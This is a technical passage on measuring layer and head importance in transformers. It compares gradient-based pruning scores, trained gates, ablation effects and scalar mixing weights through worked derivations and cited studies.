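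Michel and colleagues tested their score by removing heads from lowest-scoring to highest. They could remove about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in BERT, an early transformer for language understanding, before performance fell noticeably. This order also worked better than ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone. The advantage may be due as much to noise in the single-removal results as to the quality of the score. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, only eight significantly changed translation quality when removed alone, and removing four of those eight improved it.

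*POP* uses gradients to estimate the loss from removing whole layers. He, Fu and colleagues (2026) call the multipliers "virtual gates" because they never train them. Each layer has one gate, which scales both branches and stays at 1, and the method only records the gradient at each gate. They compute the loss on a response sampled from the model itself after giving it a prompt.

Let $p_g(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ when the gate is $g$. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the gate, so their derivatives add up to 0. For responses sampled at $g = 1$, the average gradient of the loss is therefore

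$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{dL}{dg}\right] = -\sum_y p_1(y)\, \frac{p_1'(y)}{p_1(y)} = -\sum_y p_1'(y) = 0$$

This holds whether or not the model has converged. Differentiating a second time shows that the average curvature equals the average squared gradient. The second-order estimate from Derivation 1 then becomes

$$\Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{dL}{dg}\right)^2\right]$$

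He and colleagues drop the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the ranking. They score all layers at once, using one forward and one backward pass for each of 200 sampled responses. When responses are drawn from the model, the average squared gradient is the curvature of the loss, which also explains why the spread of the gradient can help predict the effect of removing a layer.

On the model's own responses, gating raises the average loss by exactly the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original predictions and the gated ones. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it can't be negative. *POP* therefore estimates how much the model's predictions change without a layer, so a layer that makes predictions on real text worse would still get a positive score.

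Yang, Cui and Chen (2022) also use the KL divergence in *TextPruner*, a toolkit for removing heads and feed-forward neurons. They compute the divergence between the original model and the pruned one, and average the absolute value of its first-order term over inputs. Before any pruning, the two models are identical and the divergence is at its minimum, so every score under this formula is zero. The formula averages over all possible outputs before taking the absolute value, whereas *POP* samples an output and squares its gradient before averaging. Yang and colleagues nevertheless report results comparable with those from labelled data. They remove components in several rounds, and the gradients are no longer all zero once the first round has changed the model.

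Other scores use the gradients of a layer's weights instead of its gate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GradMAP*, add up the squared gradients of all the weights in a layer. This would pick up the two-weight example above, where the gate's gradient was zero. They justify the score with a bound on a first-order estimate of the squared change in loss when a layer is removed:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta L)^2\big] \leq C_i\, s_i$$

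Here $s_i$ is the score of layer $i$, and $C_i$ depends on how large the layer's output is and how strongly it responds to changes in the weights. Liu and colleagues leave $C_i$ out of the ranking because it doesn't depend on which layers they prune. But $C_i$ differs between layers. If two layers have scores of 1 and 2 and constants of 10 and 1, their bounds are 10 and 2, so the order reverses. Their method prunes well in their tests, but the bound doesn't explain why.

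Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) keep a second-order term in *Entropy Meets Importance*. They show that removing heads increases the loss by at most the sum of Michel and colleagues' gradient scores plus a term that grows with the squared size of the heads' outputs. The explicit constant in their bound relies on the assumption that the attention output feeds directly into the model's final scores, which isn't true of a layer in the middle of a transformer. They expect the first-order term to dominate, but find that accuracy on BERT drops sharply once the share of heads pruned by gradient score passes a certain point. They attribute this to the fact that the score doesn't account for where a head attends.

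### Derivation 4: a penalty makes gates depend on one another

Now train the gates of a converged model with a sparsity penalty of $k$ times the sum of the gates, where no gate can go below 0. At the optimum, each gate that is still open satisfies

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_l} = k$$

If turning a gate down further raised the loss more slowly than $k$, the saving on the penalty would be worth it, so the gate would keep falling. Each open gate stops where the two rates are equal. On the plot from Derivation 1, the ablation effect is the area under the curve, and the gate value is the point where the curve reaches height $k$. (When several gates are trained together, each curve also depends on the others' positions.)

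To get a formula for the gates, we need to know how the loss behaves near $g = 1$. By Derivation 2, the gradient there is zero. The simplest approximation is then a quadratic,

$$L(g) \approx L(\mathbf{1}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{1} - g)^\top H\, (\mathbf{1} - g)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the gates. A diagonal entry $H_{ll}$ is the curvature for one layer. An off-diagonal entry describes how the cost of turning down one layer depends on how far another is turned down. If $H$ is positive definite and no gate has reached 0, the optimum is

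$$g = \mathbf{1} - k H^{-1} \mathbf{1}$$

In the same approximation, the ablation effect of layer $l$ is $\Delta_l = \frac{1}{2}H_{ll}$. If $H$ is diagonal, so that layers don't interact, each gate is $1 - k/H_{ll} = 1 - k/(2\Delta_l)$. Gates and ablation effects then rank the layers identically, which is the best mathematical case for reading gates as importance scores.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2022) use nearly the same quadratic to prune heads and feed-forward filters in *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers*. They drop the gradient term by assuming the model has converged, then replace $H$ with an average of products of per-example gradients on labelled data. Unlike in *POP*, that average equals the curvature only if the model's predictions match the distribution of the labels. Because searching with the full matrix is impractical, they first treat it as diagonal and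 use each component's diagonal entry as its importance score. They later adjust the selection to account for interactions within a layer.

*OrthoReg (2020)* objects to adding up individual scores in image networks, because filters in the same layer are often highly correlated. The same can happen between transformer layers. Take three layers with

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

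and $k = 0.5$. Removing layer 1 alone costs 0.5, removing layer 2 alone also costs 0.5, and removing layer 3 costs 0.6. But removing layers 1 and 2 together costs $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.9) = 1.9$, nearly twice the sum of the separate costs. Either layer can largely stand in for the other.

The gates for layers 1, 2 and 3 are 0.74, 0.74 and 0.58, so layer 3 has the lowest gate despite having the highest ablation effect. This happens because the penalty lowers all the gates at once. Turning down layer 1 raises the loss more when layer 2 is also turned down, so each layer in the pair acts as if it had a curvature of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, compared with 1.2 for layer 3. Single ablation doesn't measure this interaction, because it removes one layer while the other remains at full strength.

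The gates of two similar layers can also differ far more than their ablation effects do. The table compares the original example with one in which $H_{22}$ is raised from 1 to 1.05 and everything else stays the same. It also includes a stronger penalty of $k = 1.3$.

| | Layer | Ablation effect | Gate at $k = 0.5$ | Gate at $k = 1.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H_{22} = 1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
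| | 2 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| | 3 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0 |
| $H_{22} = 1.05$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 0.525 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| | 3 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0 |

Layer 1's gate fell from 0.74 to 0.69 even though its own curvature didn't change. The two layers do nearly the same job and the penalty weights their gates equally, so the total loss is lower when more of the slightly more useful layer is kept. If we also raised $H_{12}$ to 1, the gates at $k = 0.5$ would be 0.5 and 1, while the ablation effects would still be 0.5 and 0.525. A large gap between two gates can therefore reflect a small difference in usefulness between layers that can nearly replace each other.

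At $k = 1.3$, layer 3 closes first in both versions, although removing it alone raises the loss more than removing any other single layer. The gates are therefore a wrong guide if we want to remove exactly one layer. With $H_{22} = 1.05$, raising the penalty further closes layer 1 next, and removing layers 1 and 3 raises the loss by 1.1, the least of any pair. Removing layers 1 and 2, which have the smallest ablation effects, would raise it by 1.925. Ablation correctly measures the effect of losing one layer, but the gates also respond to what happens when other layers are weakened, which makes them a better guide to which pair to remove here.

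Measuring again after each removal solves this problem too. Once layer 1 is gone, removing layer 2 raises the loss by 1.425 and removing layer 3 still raises it by only 0.6, so layer 3 is clearly the better one to remove next. Updating the scores also matters a great deal in practice. Yang and colleagues got very low accuracy when they removed half of the heads and feed-forward neurons in one round, and they recommend at least eight rounds. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) likewise found that pruning gave clearly worse results when they computed the scores once than when they recomputed them along the way. Liu and colleagues recompute their scores after removing each layer.

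Interactions can also have the opposite sign. Suppose $H_{12} = -0.9$, as might happen if layer 2 mostly corrects something that layer 1 adds. Removing either layer alone still raises the loss by 0.5, but removing both raises it by only 0.1. With $k = 0.5$, both gates close completely. Single ablation would make both layers look worth keeping. It would also be wrong to conclude from the closed gates that each layer is useless, because the two layers contribute little together but keeping only one is worse than removing both.

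### Why a quadratic is a poor guide to removing a whole layer

The three-layer example assumes that the quadratic holds all the way from $g = 1$ to $g = 0$. This can be reasonable for a small component. In the 2019 experiments by Molchanov and colleagues, even the first-order score had a rank correlation above 0.93 with the measured effect of removing single filters from three large image networks. But turning down a whole transformer layer affects all the later layers, whose attention patterns, normalisation and feed-forward units respond nonlinearly. The effect of weakening a layer by 5% may therefore not predict the effect of removing it.

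Let $u = 1 - g$ be how far we have turned a layer down, and compare two layers that don't interact:

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}u^2, \qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 + 5u^{20}$$

For both layers, the loss has a gradient of 0 and a curvature of 1 at $g = 1$, so any score based only on those two numbers is the same for both. With $k = 0.5$, both gates also stop at 0.50, because the extra term is still negligible there. But removing layer A increases the loss by 0.5, while removing layer B increases it by 5.5. A trained gate's value reflects more of the loss curve than a gradient score does, because the gate moves away from 1 during training, but it doesn't reflect the part of the curve below the point where the gate stops.

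He and colleagues argue in an appendix that their score accounts for this danger because, if skipping a layer badly distorted the input to later layers, the gradient would vary widely and the score would be high. That is true only if the distortion already shows when the gate is slightly below 1. Their experiments give more direct evidence. They estimated separate scores for reading the prompt and for generating the answer, and the last layers scored close to zero for reading the prompt. When Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for text and images, skipped the last third of its layers while reading the prompt, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell only from 81.50% to 80.21%. Skipping the first third instead reduced accuracy to 0.15%.

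The scores had identified the correct end of the network, but He and colleagues describe the first layers' scores for this stage as moderate, which hardly suggests a complete collapse. The test also removed 12 layers at once, so it doesn't show how well each score predicts the loss from removing that layer alone. *HydraHead (2026)*, which ranks attention heads with a first-order estimate, similarly reports that its scores are accurate enough to identify the top heads but not to give the size of each head's effect. It adds that even measured effects can be too small when backup heads compensate for the removed head.

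Gates and ablation effects can rank layers the same way even if the loss isn't quadratic. Suppose the layers don't interact, and the loss rises faster and faster as we turn each layer down. If it rises faster for layer A than for layer B at every gate value between 0 and 1, then A has the larger area under its curve, and so the larger ablation effect. A's curve also reaches height $k$ at a higher gate value, so A has the larger gate unless the penalty has closed both. If the curves cross, the ranking by gates can depend on the strength of the penalty, but the ablation effects don't.

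## What besides importance changes a gate's value?

Two models with different gate values can compute the same function, and so have the same ablation effects. Within one model, two equally useful layers can end up with different gate values because of their depth, the gates' starting values or noise in training.

### The gate and the weights can exchange scale

A gated branch adds $gWz$ to the residual stream (Derivation 2), so only the product of the gate $g$ and the last weight matrix $W$ matters. For example, halving the gate from 0.8 to 0.4 and doubling every entry of $W$ gives the same model. Because of this rescaling symmetry, the training data alone don't determine a gate's raw value when gates and weights train together.

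Everett (2026) proves a broader version in *Transforming Rank* for branches with $M$ weight matrices, no biases and an activation function that satisfies $\sigma(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\sigma(z)$ for positive $\alpha$, as ReLU does. Multiplying every matrix by $\alpha$ multiplies the branch's output by $\alpha^M$, so with a scale $\beta$ in front, only the product $\beta\alpha^M$ affects the function. With two matrices, for example, doubling both and dividing $\beta$ by four leaves the function unchanged. LLaMA's feed-forward branches use SiLU, which doesn't have this property, but multiplying the last matrix by a factor and dividing the gate by the same factor still leaves the function unchanged, because there is no nonlinearity between them.

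Equivalent models stay equivalent during training only if developers also rescale the optimiser's settings, as in *LoopTitan*'s proof for fixed scales. Everett shows that if the matrices are $\lambda$ times larger and $\beta$ is correspondingly smaller, the matrices' learning rate must be $\lambda^2$ times larger for plain gradient descent and $\lambda$ times larger for Adam. Developers normally use the same settings at every scale, so the starting sizes and the optimiser affect which of the equivalent gate values a run reaches.

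We can calculate a gate's final value for plain gradient descent with very small steps and no weight decay. For any gate value, the identity from Derivation 2 becomes $g\,\frac{dL}{dg} = \langle W, \frac{dL}{dW}\rangle$, so $g^2$ and $\lVert W \rVert^2$ change at the same rate and their difference stays constant. Suppose two layers have gates that start at 1 and products $g\lVert W \rVert$ that end at 6. If $\lVert W \rVert$ starts at 1 in the first layer and 3 in the second, their gates end at 2.45 and 1.79.

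Weight decay selects a different pair. With decay strengths $m_g$ on the gate and $m_W$ on the matrix, the pair with the lowest penalty for a given product $p$ has

$$g^2 = p\,\sqrt{m_W/m_g}$$

If the gate times the matrix norm is fixed at $p = 6$, equal weight decay on both gives a gate of 2.45, and decaying the gate a quarter as strongly gives 3.46. If the gate has no decay, training can keep reducing the penalty by shrinking the matrix and raising the gate. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests a similar shift in ordinary transformers. Regularisation keeps the weights small, so the large outputs of later layers probably come from the learned scale in the normalisation step before each branch.

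Freezing the weights $W$ removes the problem. If the weights are trained along with the gate, we can compare the size of the gated output, $\lVert gWz \rVert$, which is the same for all pairs of $g$ and $W$ with the same product. We can also normalise the branch's output just before the gate, without a learned scale, so that the size of $W$ no longer matters.

### All the gates can share a scale with the embedding

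A second symmetry links gates in different layers. In pre-norm transformers such as LLaMA, normalisation comes before each branch and again before the model computes its output. Multiply the embedding and every gate by the same positive number $c$. The first branch computes the same vector as before, because normalisation removes the factor $c$ from its input. Its gate then adds $c$ times as much to a stream that is $c$ times as large. The same happens at every later branch, and the last normalisation removes $c$ from the output. (This ignores the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and assumes that $c$ doesn't also rescale the matrix that produces the output scores.)

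Only the ratios among the gates and the embedding size matter, so a model with an embedding of size 1 and gates of 0.2 and 0.4 is equivalent to one with an embedding of size 5 and gates of 1 and 2. Yet a rule such as "remove every layer with a gate below 0.3" would remove one layer from the first model and none from the second. Everett cites a related 2025 proof by Blake and colleagues that any pre-norm network is equivalent to one whose stream stays at a fixed size, with multipliers at each layer that preserve the ratio of branch to stream.

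This freedom can also make a sparsity penalty ineffective. If the embedding trains along with the gates, dividing the embedding and every gate by 100 removes 99% of an absolute-value penalty on the gates without changing the model's predictions. The gates would then shrink without any layer becoming less important. Freezing the embedding or fixing its size prevents this, and the embedding is already frozen when only the gates train. For an already trained model, dividing each gate by the typical size of the embedding gives values that don't depend on $c$.

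### The same gate means less in a deeper layer

Even these ratios don't make layers at different depths comparable, because the stream grows as layers add to it. Its squared size after a gated addition is

$$\lVert h + g f \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2g\,\langle h, f\rangle + g^2 \lVert f \rVert^2$$

As Everett explains, a branch's output is roughly uncorrelated with the stream at the start of training, so the middle term is close to zero. Normalising the branch's input also keeps $\lVert f \rVert$ about the same at every depth. If all gates are 1, and the embedding and every layer's output have size 1, the stream entering layer $l$ has size $\sqrt{l}$. Layer 1 then adds a vector as large as its input, layer 16 adds one a quarter the size of its input, and layer 64 adds one an eighth the size of its input. A post-norm transformer normalises the stream itself after each addition, so the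 stream doesn't grow this way.

The relative contribution, the ratio that Touvron and colleagues measured for LayerScale, corrects for this growth:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{|g^{(l)}|\,\lVert f^{(l)}(h^{(l)}) \rVert}{\lVert h^{(l)} \rVert}$$

A branch's relative contribution is the size of what it adds to the stream divided by the size of the stream, usually averaged over tokens. Both symmetries leave it unchanged, so it is a better basis for comparing layers than the raw gate. But it can change even when the layer does not. In *GPAS*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained gates that shrink the stream instead of a branch's output. The normalisation before the next branch cancels the shrinking, so that branch computes the same vector but adds it to a smaller stream. Halving the stream therefore doubles the branch's relative contribution.

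In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a pre-norm model with 130 million parameters, and the variance in its final layer kept growing during training, to as much as 175. They argue that deep layers in such models pass on their input almost unchanged. When they removed layers one at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, many of those beyond the 18th made little difference to accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model, removing deep layers did more damage than removing early ones. They found the same contrast between two small models that differed only in where they applied normalisation, which is good evidence that its placement matters. None of these models has layer gates, so in effect every gate was 1, yet the effect of removing a layer varied greatly with depth.

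It is less clear that controlling the growth in variance makes deep layers more useful. Sun and colleagues multiplied the normalised input of each branch in layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. In the small model, this held the final layer's variance to about 25, and removing deep layers then did more harm. It also lowered the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of a billion-parameter model from 17.02 to 15.71. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the same scaling did not improve the use of later layers on three diagnostics and concentrated computation in earlier layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that deeper models have a higher final variance and use their layers less effectively, although the models in its variance comparison also differed in parameter count.

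The relative contribution ignores the direction of a layer's output, so it doesn't measure an ablation effect either. If layer A adds $(5, 0)$ to a stream vector of $(10, 0)$, its relative contribution is 0.5. If layer B instead adds $(0, 2)$ to the same vector, its relative contribution is 0.2. A's output only lengthens the vector, so the next branch receives the same input after normalisation, while B's output turns the vector by about 11 degrees and changes what the next branch computes. A does reduce the influence of later outputs, because they are added to a longer vector, but B could easily have the larger ablation effect. That effect also depends on whether the change in direction affects the model's predictions, which can't be determined from the size of the output.

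### Neighbouring layers can partly cancel

Relative contributions also measure each layer on its own, although one layer can undo part of what the previous layer added. The sum of two vectors of size 1 has size 1.41 if they are at right angles, but only 0.45 if their cosine is −0.9. Two layers whose outputs were like the second pair would both have large relative contributions but together add little to the stream.

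Typical cancellation is much milder than that. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) reports that Patrawala and colleagues found in 2025 that the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2 in five of seven model families. At that cosine, the sum of two vectors of equal length is about 11% shorter than if they were at right angles. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the cosine in ten models after removing components that could distort it, such as each layer's average output. In the part of the network they examined, the average was between −0.222 and −0.127 in five models, between −0.052 and −0.029 in four, and slightly positive in one.

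Dam and Gopalakrishnan trace cancellation to the shape of the activation function. In the feed-forward branches of these ten models, each neuron has its own input-dependent gate, separate from the layer gate. SiLU and GELU are slightly negative when their input is negative, so a neuron with a closed gate still passes on a small negative multiple of what it reads. Summed over many neurons, this subtracts part of the average direction that the branch reads. Patrawala and colleagues had suggested instead that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, which would make cancellation a sign of which contributions the model does not use.

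The researchers then tested whether the branch singles out the previous layer's output. It opposed the same layer's output from a different token at least as strongly. They also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the activation function. The average cosine rose from −0.184 to 0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same training with the function unchanged. Prediction loss was 0.165 nats higher than in that control. Cancellation is therefore weak evidence that what the earlier layer added is useless to the model.

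When a layer partly opposes the output of the layer before it, turning the earlier layer down changes the stream by less than the size of its output would suggest. In Qwen2.5-0.5B before this training, removing a layer's output made the next feed-forward branch add back about 0.336 of it on average, because there was less to oppose. If the removed vector had size 10, the stream would be short by about 6.6 in that direction after the next layer, not 10, leaving out any change in the next layer's attention. Neither the earlier layer's gate nor its relative contribution reflects this response. We can detect the problem by reporting the cosine between neighbouring outputs and the size of their sum, and by removing neighbours together as well as separately.

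### The optimiser can stop before the gate reaches its best value

Gates also depend on how the training run went. Suppose the loss is quadratic in a gate, with its minimum at $g^*$ and curvature $H$. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then gives, after $t$ steps,

$$g_t = g^* + (1 - \eta H)^t\,(g_0 - g^*)$$

The starting value $g_0$ matters until the second term is close to zero, which takes longer for layers with low curvature. In the table, the best gate value is 0.2 for both layers, the learning rate is 0.01, and training stops after 100 steps.

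| Layer | Curvature | Gate when started at 1 | Gate when started at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The starting value can change which of two layers ends up with the higher gate, only because one gate moves more slowly than the other during training. We can check for this by training from at least two starting values and continuing until the results agree.

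Weight decay pulls the trainable parameter towards zero, and the effect depends on the gate's form. A plain gate moves towards 0, which switches the layer off, but a sigmoid gate moves towards 0.5. A useless layer could therefore end with its gate half open. The pull can also be too slow to matter. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, AdamW lowers the plain gate of a useless layer from 1 to only 0.82 in 2,000 steps. It is safer to exempt the gates from weight decay and apply any sparsity penalty to the gate values themselves.

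Noise from small batches can move a gate even if its average gradient is zero. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so weak noise produces steps about as large as strong noise does. If the noise is independent from step to step, a gate trained with learning rate $\eta$ moves by about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is 0.45 after 2,000 steps, which would be enough to reorder many layers. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of the run and averaging over several runs both reduce this effect.

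Training may also miss good gate values that are known to exist. Sun and colleagues found that multiplying the output of every branch by a fixed $1/\sqrt{l}$ slightly improved their small model's perplexity, from 26.73 to 26.53. Learned scales on the branches could have taken the same values, but perplexity was higher with them, at 27.41 with one learned scalar per branch and 27.93 with LayerScale.

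A gate value near zero can be hard to interpret, as a study of a different kind of gate shows. In *The Gate Always Closes*, Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026) froze the original weights of vision-language models, which take both images and text, and added a signal about how regions of the image relate to one another. A learned gate controlled the signal's strength, and in most runs they also trained a LoRA update. These gates control an extra input, not a layer, so the results aren't direct evidence about layer gates, but the same optimisation problems can arise.

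The researchers describe the gate as closing in every design they trained, but the gate parameters started at 0, and one ended at 0.005. We can't tell from that value alone whether training acted to shut out the signal or never consistently moved the gate in either direction.

Farazi and colleagues measured the gradient of one gate on 120 pairs of correct and incorrect captions. For a paired loss, which compares the two captions, the average gradient was 0.674 with a standard error of 3.512, which is indistinguishable from zero. They infer that this loss gives the gate no usable signal at the batch sizes they used. They attribute this to the added signal depending only on the image, which makes it the same for both captions and gives it little effect on the difference between them. For the ordinary prediction loss, the average gradient was 2.4 standard errors from zero, so the method could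 detect a gradient. If the true average for the paired loss were 0.674, putting it two standard errors from zero would take about 13,000 pairs.

This doesn't explain all their results. One gate trained on the paired loss fell steadily from 0 to −8.5 over 50,000 steps, and we wouldn't expect that from noise alone. The researchers suggest that the signal makes the loss worse through second-order effects, but their estimate of the curvature was also indistinguishable from zero. The gate that ended at 0.005 trained on the ordinary loss, so the missing gradient for the paired loss doesn't directly explain why it stalled.

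A nearly closed gate also did not always mean a negligible effect. With the gate at 0.005, accuracy on questions about relations between objects was 6.7 percentage points lower than with the signal set to zero. The signal occupied its own token positions, where the first normalisation step amplified very small values about 316-fold. A layer gate is unlikely to cause such an extreme effect, because the layer's output is added to a stream that already contains the embedding and earlier outputs. But Farazi and colleagues recommend testing the effect by ablation, and that applies to layer gates too. Reporting each gate's average gradient with its standard error also helps, because the value of a gate that stopped for lack of a measurable gradient is weak evidence about the layer.

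### Softmax gates compete for a fixed total

A softmax over $N$ layers, scaled so that the gates average 1, gives

$$g_l = N\,\frac{e^{\theta_l}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_k}}$$

With three layers and equal parameters, every gate is 1. Raising $\theta_1$ by 1 changes the gates to 1.73, 0.64 and 0.64. The gates of layers 2 and 3 fall by 36% even though nothing about those layers has changed.

Competition also affects the direction in which gates move. Differentiating the loss gives

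$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_l} = g_l\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_l} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k g_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_k}\right)$$

so each layer's slope counts only in comparison with the weighted average. Let the three gates start at 1, with slopes of −0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. Turning up any one of the layers alone would reduce the loss. But the average slope is −0.2, so gradient descent lowers the gate of the second layer, raises that of the first and leaves the third where it is. A falling softmax gate can therefore belong to a layer that the model would benefit from using more.

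Layers compete similarly when a method keeps a fixed number of them, as *TinyFusion* does within each block. A layer can be dropped because its neighbours are unusually useful, while a less useful layer survives in a weaker block. Independent sigmoid gates don't force layers to compete, although redundancy between layers still links the gates' values. If the gates have to use a softmax, differences between the parameters are easier to interpret than the gates themselves. Raising $\theta_1$ leaves $\theta_2 - \theta_3$ unchanged, so it can't by itself change the ratio of the second gate to the third.

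## Do learned weights over layer outputs show which layers hold the information?

Researchers can also learn a weight for every layer without putting a gate in the model. They freeze the model, run text or speech through it and record the vector at every depth. They then train a separate classifier for a task such as labelling parts of speech, giving it a weighted average of those vectors and learning the weights along with the classifier. This method is called scalar mixing, and many researchers take a large weight as a sign that the layer matters for the task.

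The method comes from ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent layers. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, represent token $k$ as

$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{L} s_j\, h_{k,j}$$

where $h_{k,j}$ is the token's vector at layer $j$ and layer 0 is the embedding. The mixing weights $s_j$ come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1. The number $\gamma$, also learned, scales the whole average. Each task has its own weights.

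Setting a mixing weight to 0 removes one layer's output vector from the classifier's input but, unlike setting a layer gate to 0, doesn't change the model's computation. Mixing weights therefore come closer to measuring readability than any of the other four kinds of importance.

### A mixing weight describes a depth in the stream

In a pre-norm transformer, the classifier averages the residual stream at different depths, so we can also write the average in terms of what each layer adds:

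$$\sum_{j=0}^{L} s_j\, h^{(j)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \Big(\sum_{j \geq k} s_j\Big) f^{(k)}$$

Here $h^{(j)}$ is the stream after layer $j$, and $f^{(k)}$ is the output that layer $k$ adds to it. The coefficient on $f^{(k)}$ in the average is the sum of the mixing weights from layer $k$ upwards. Suppose the weights after layers 1 to 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, with none on the embedding. The four layers' outputs then have coefficients of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. Layer 3 has the largest mixing weight, but layer 1's output has the largest coefficient, as it would for any set of weights. A high weight at layer 3 therefore doesn't show that layer 3 added the useful information.

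### How the weights became a map of the model

ELMo's results gave little reason to treat the exact weights as evidence of which layers hold the information. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, the top layer alone scored 84.7. A strong penalty that kept the weights nearly equal gave 85.0, and letting them vary gave 85.2, so most of the gain came from using all the layers. The weights also depended on where the weighted average of the layers entered the task model. At the input, the SQuAD model had by far the most weight on the first recurrent layer, while at the output the weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers across tasks, even though each layer held the same information in both places.

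A companion study, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), found better support for the view that learned weights show which layers hold the information. For parsing, which recovers the phrase structure of a sentence, the largest weights were at or near the layers where a simple linear parser did best. But for semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom, the weights were almost constant because the researchers had to penalise them to keep training stable. Such a penalty can flatten the weights even if the layers differ.

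In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used the weights to place eight linguistic tasks at different depths of BERT. They took a higher weight as evidence that a layer contains more information about the task, and summarised each task's weights by their average depth, or centre of gravity. In the 24-layer model, parts of speech had the lowest centre of gravity, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference (which words refer to the same thing).

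As a second measure, they trained a series of classifiers, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain in score:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}\big(P^{(\ell)}\big) - \mathrm{Score}\big(P^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

where $P^{(\ell)}$ uses layers 0 to $\ell$. Both measures put the tasks in broadly the same order, which is good evidence for the order itself. They disagreed about the depths. For many tasks the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a classifier can guess from shallow cues. For instance, 89% of part-of-speech labels were already correct from the embeddings alone.

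If layers 8 and 15 hold the same information, the two measures can also favour different layers. The gain goes to layer 8 because it comes first, but the mixing weights could be larger for layer 15 if the information is easier to extract there. A centre of gravity can also mislead, because equal weights on layers 0 to 24 have the same average depth, 12, as weights that are all on layer 12. Tenney and colleagues therefore report how far each set of weights departs from equality, and the weights for two of the semantic tasks were close to equal.

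de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated both measurements with a Dutch BERT model and a multilingual one. The weights for part-of-speech tagging and for dependency parsing looked much the same on two different datasets, so they were not just noise. But the researchers warn that the weights depend only on the training data and may not show which layers matter for unseen data. In their tests, adding the last layers sometimes lowered accuracy on new text, although a classifier with access to more layers could have ignored them. They take this as a sign of overfitting.

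They also found that one profile per task hides a lot of variation, because the best depth for tagging depends on the word. Among words that at least one single-layer classifier mislabelled, the scores for closed classes such as pronouns rose for about six layers and then held steady. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers.

Later work put the weights inside the model, where they affect its computation. *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023) describes ELC-BERT, in which each layer takes as input a softmax-weighted average of the outputs of all earlier layers. Charpentier and Samuel interpret the weights only in a version that first scales every output to the same length, because differences in length otherwise make the weights hard to interpret. In that version, layers 1 to 5 put extra weight on the embedding, and layers 6 to 10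 put almost no weight on layers 0 to 3. Charpentier and Samuel suggest that the lower group handles surface features and the upper group handles more linguistic ones.

A low weight on one connection doesn't make the earlier layer dispensable. Layers 6 to 10 could get the embedding's information indirectly, because they gave weight to layers 4 and 5, which had drawn on the embedding. Scores on standard tests are also weak evidence of whether the weights rank layers correctly. ELC-BERT scored 85.3 on a grammar test, while the model it was based on scored 85.8. On a set of language-understanding tasks, ELC-BERT scored 78.3 and the original model 77.9, a gain that the researchers say could be random variation.

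### The SUPERB study compared weights with single layers

The most direct test of mixing weights comes from speech research. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes SUPERB, a benchmark that tests frozen speech models on 15 tasks. A small classifier for each task receives a softmax-weighted average of all the layers. This works well. In wav2vec 2.0 Base, for example, using the average instead of the last layer alone cut the error rate for recognising phonemes (the individual sounds of speech) from 28.37% to 5.74%.

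To test whether the weights identify the best layers, Yang and colleagues trained additional classifiers, each on a single layer, using only the odd-numbered layers to limit computation. Their plots for wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large compare each layer's weight with its performance alone, and the table gives the rank correlations they report for five tasks.

| Task | What the system must do | Rank correlation |
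|---|---|---|
| Phoneme recognition | Transcribe individual speech sounds | 0.39 |
| Speaker identification | Recognise who is speaking | 0.49 |
| Emotion recognition | Classify the speaker's emotion | 0.37 |
| Voice conversion | Say the same words in another person's voice | −0.69 |
| Speech enhancement | Remove background noise | 0.71 |

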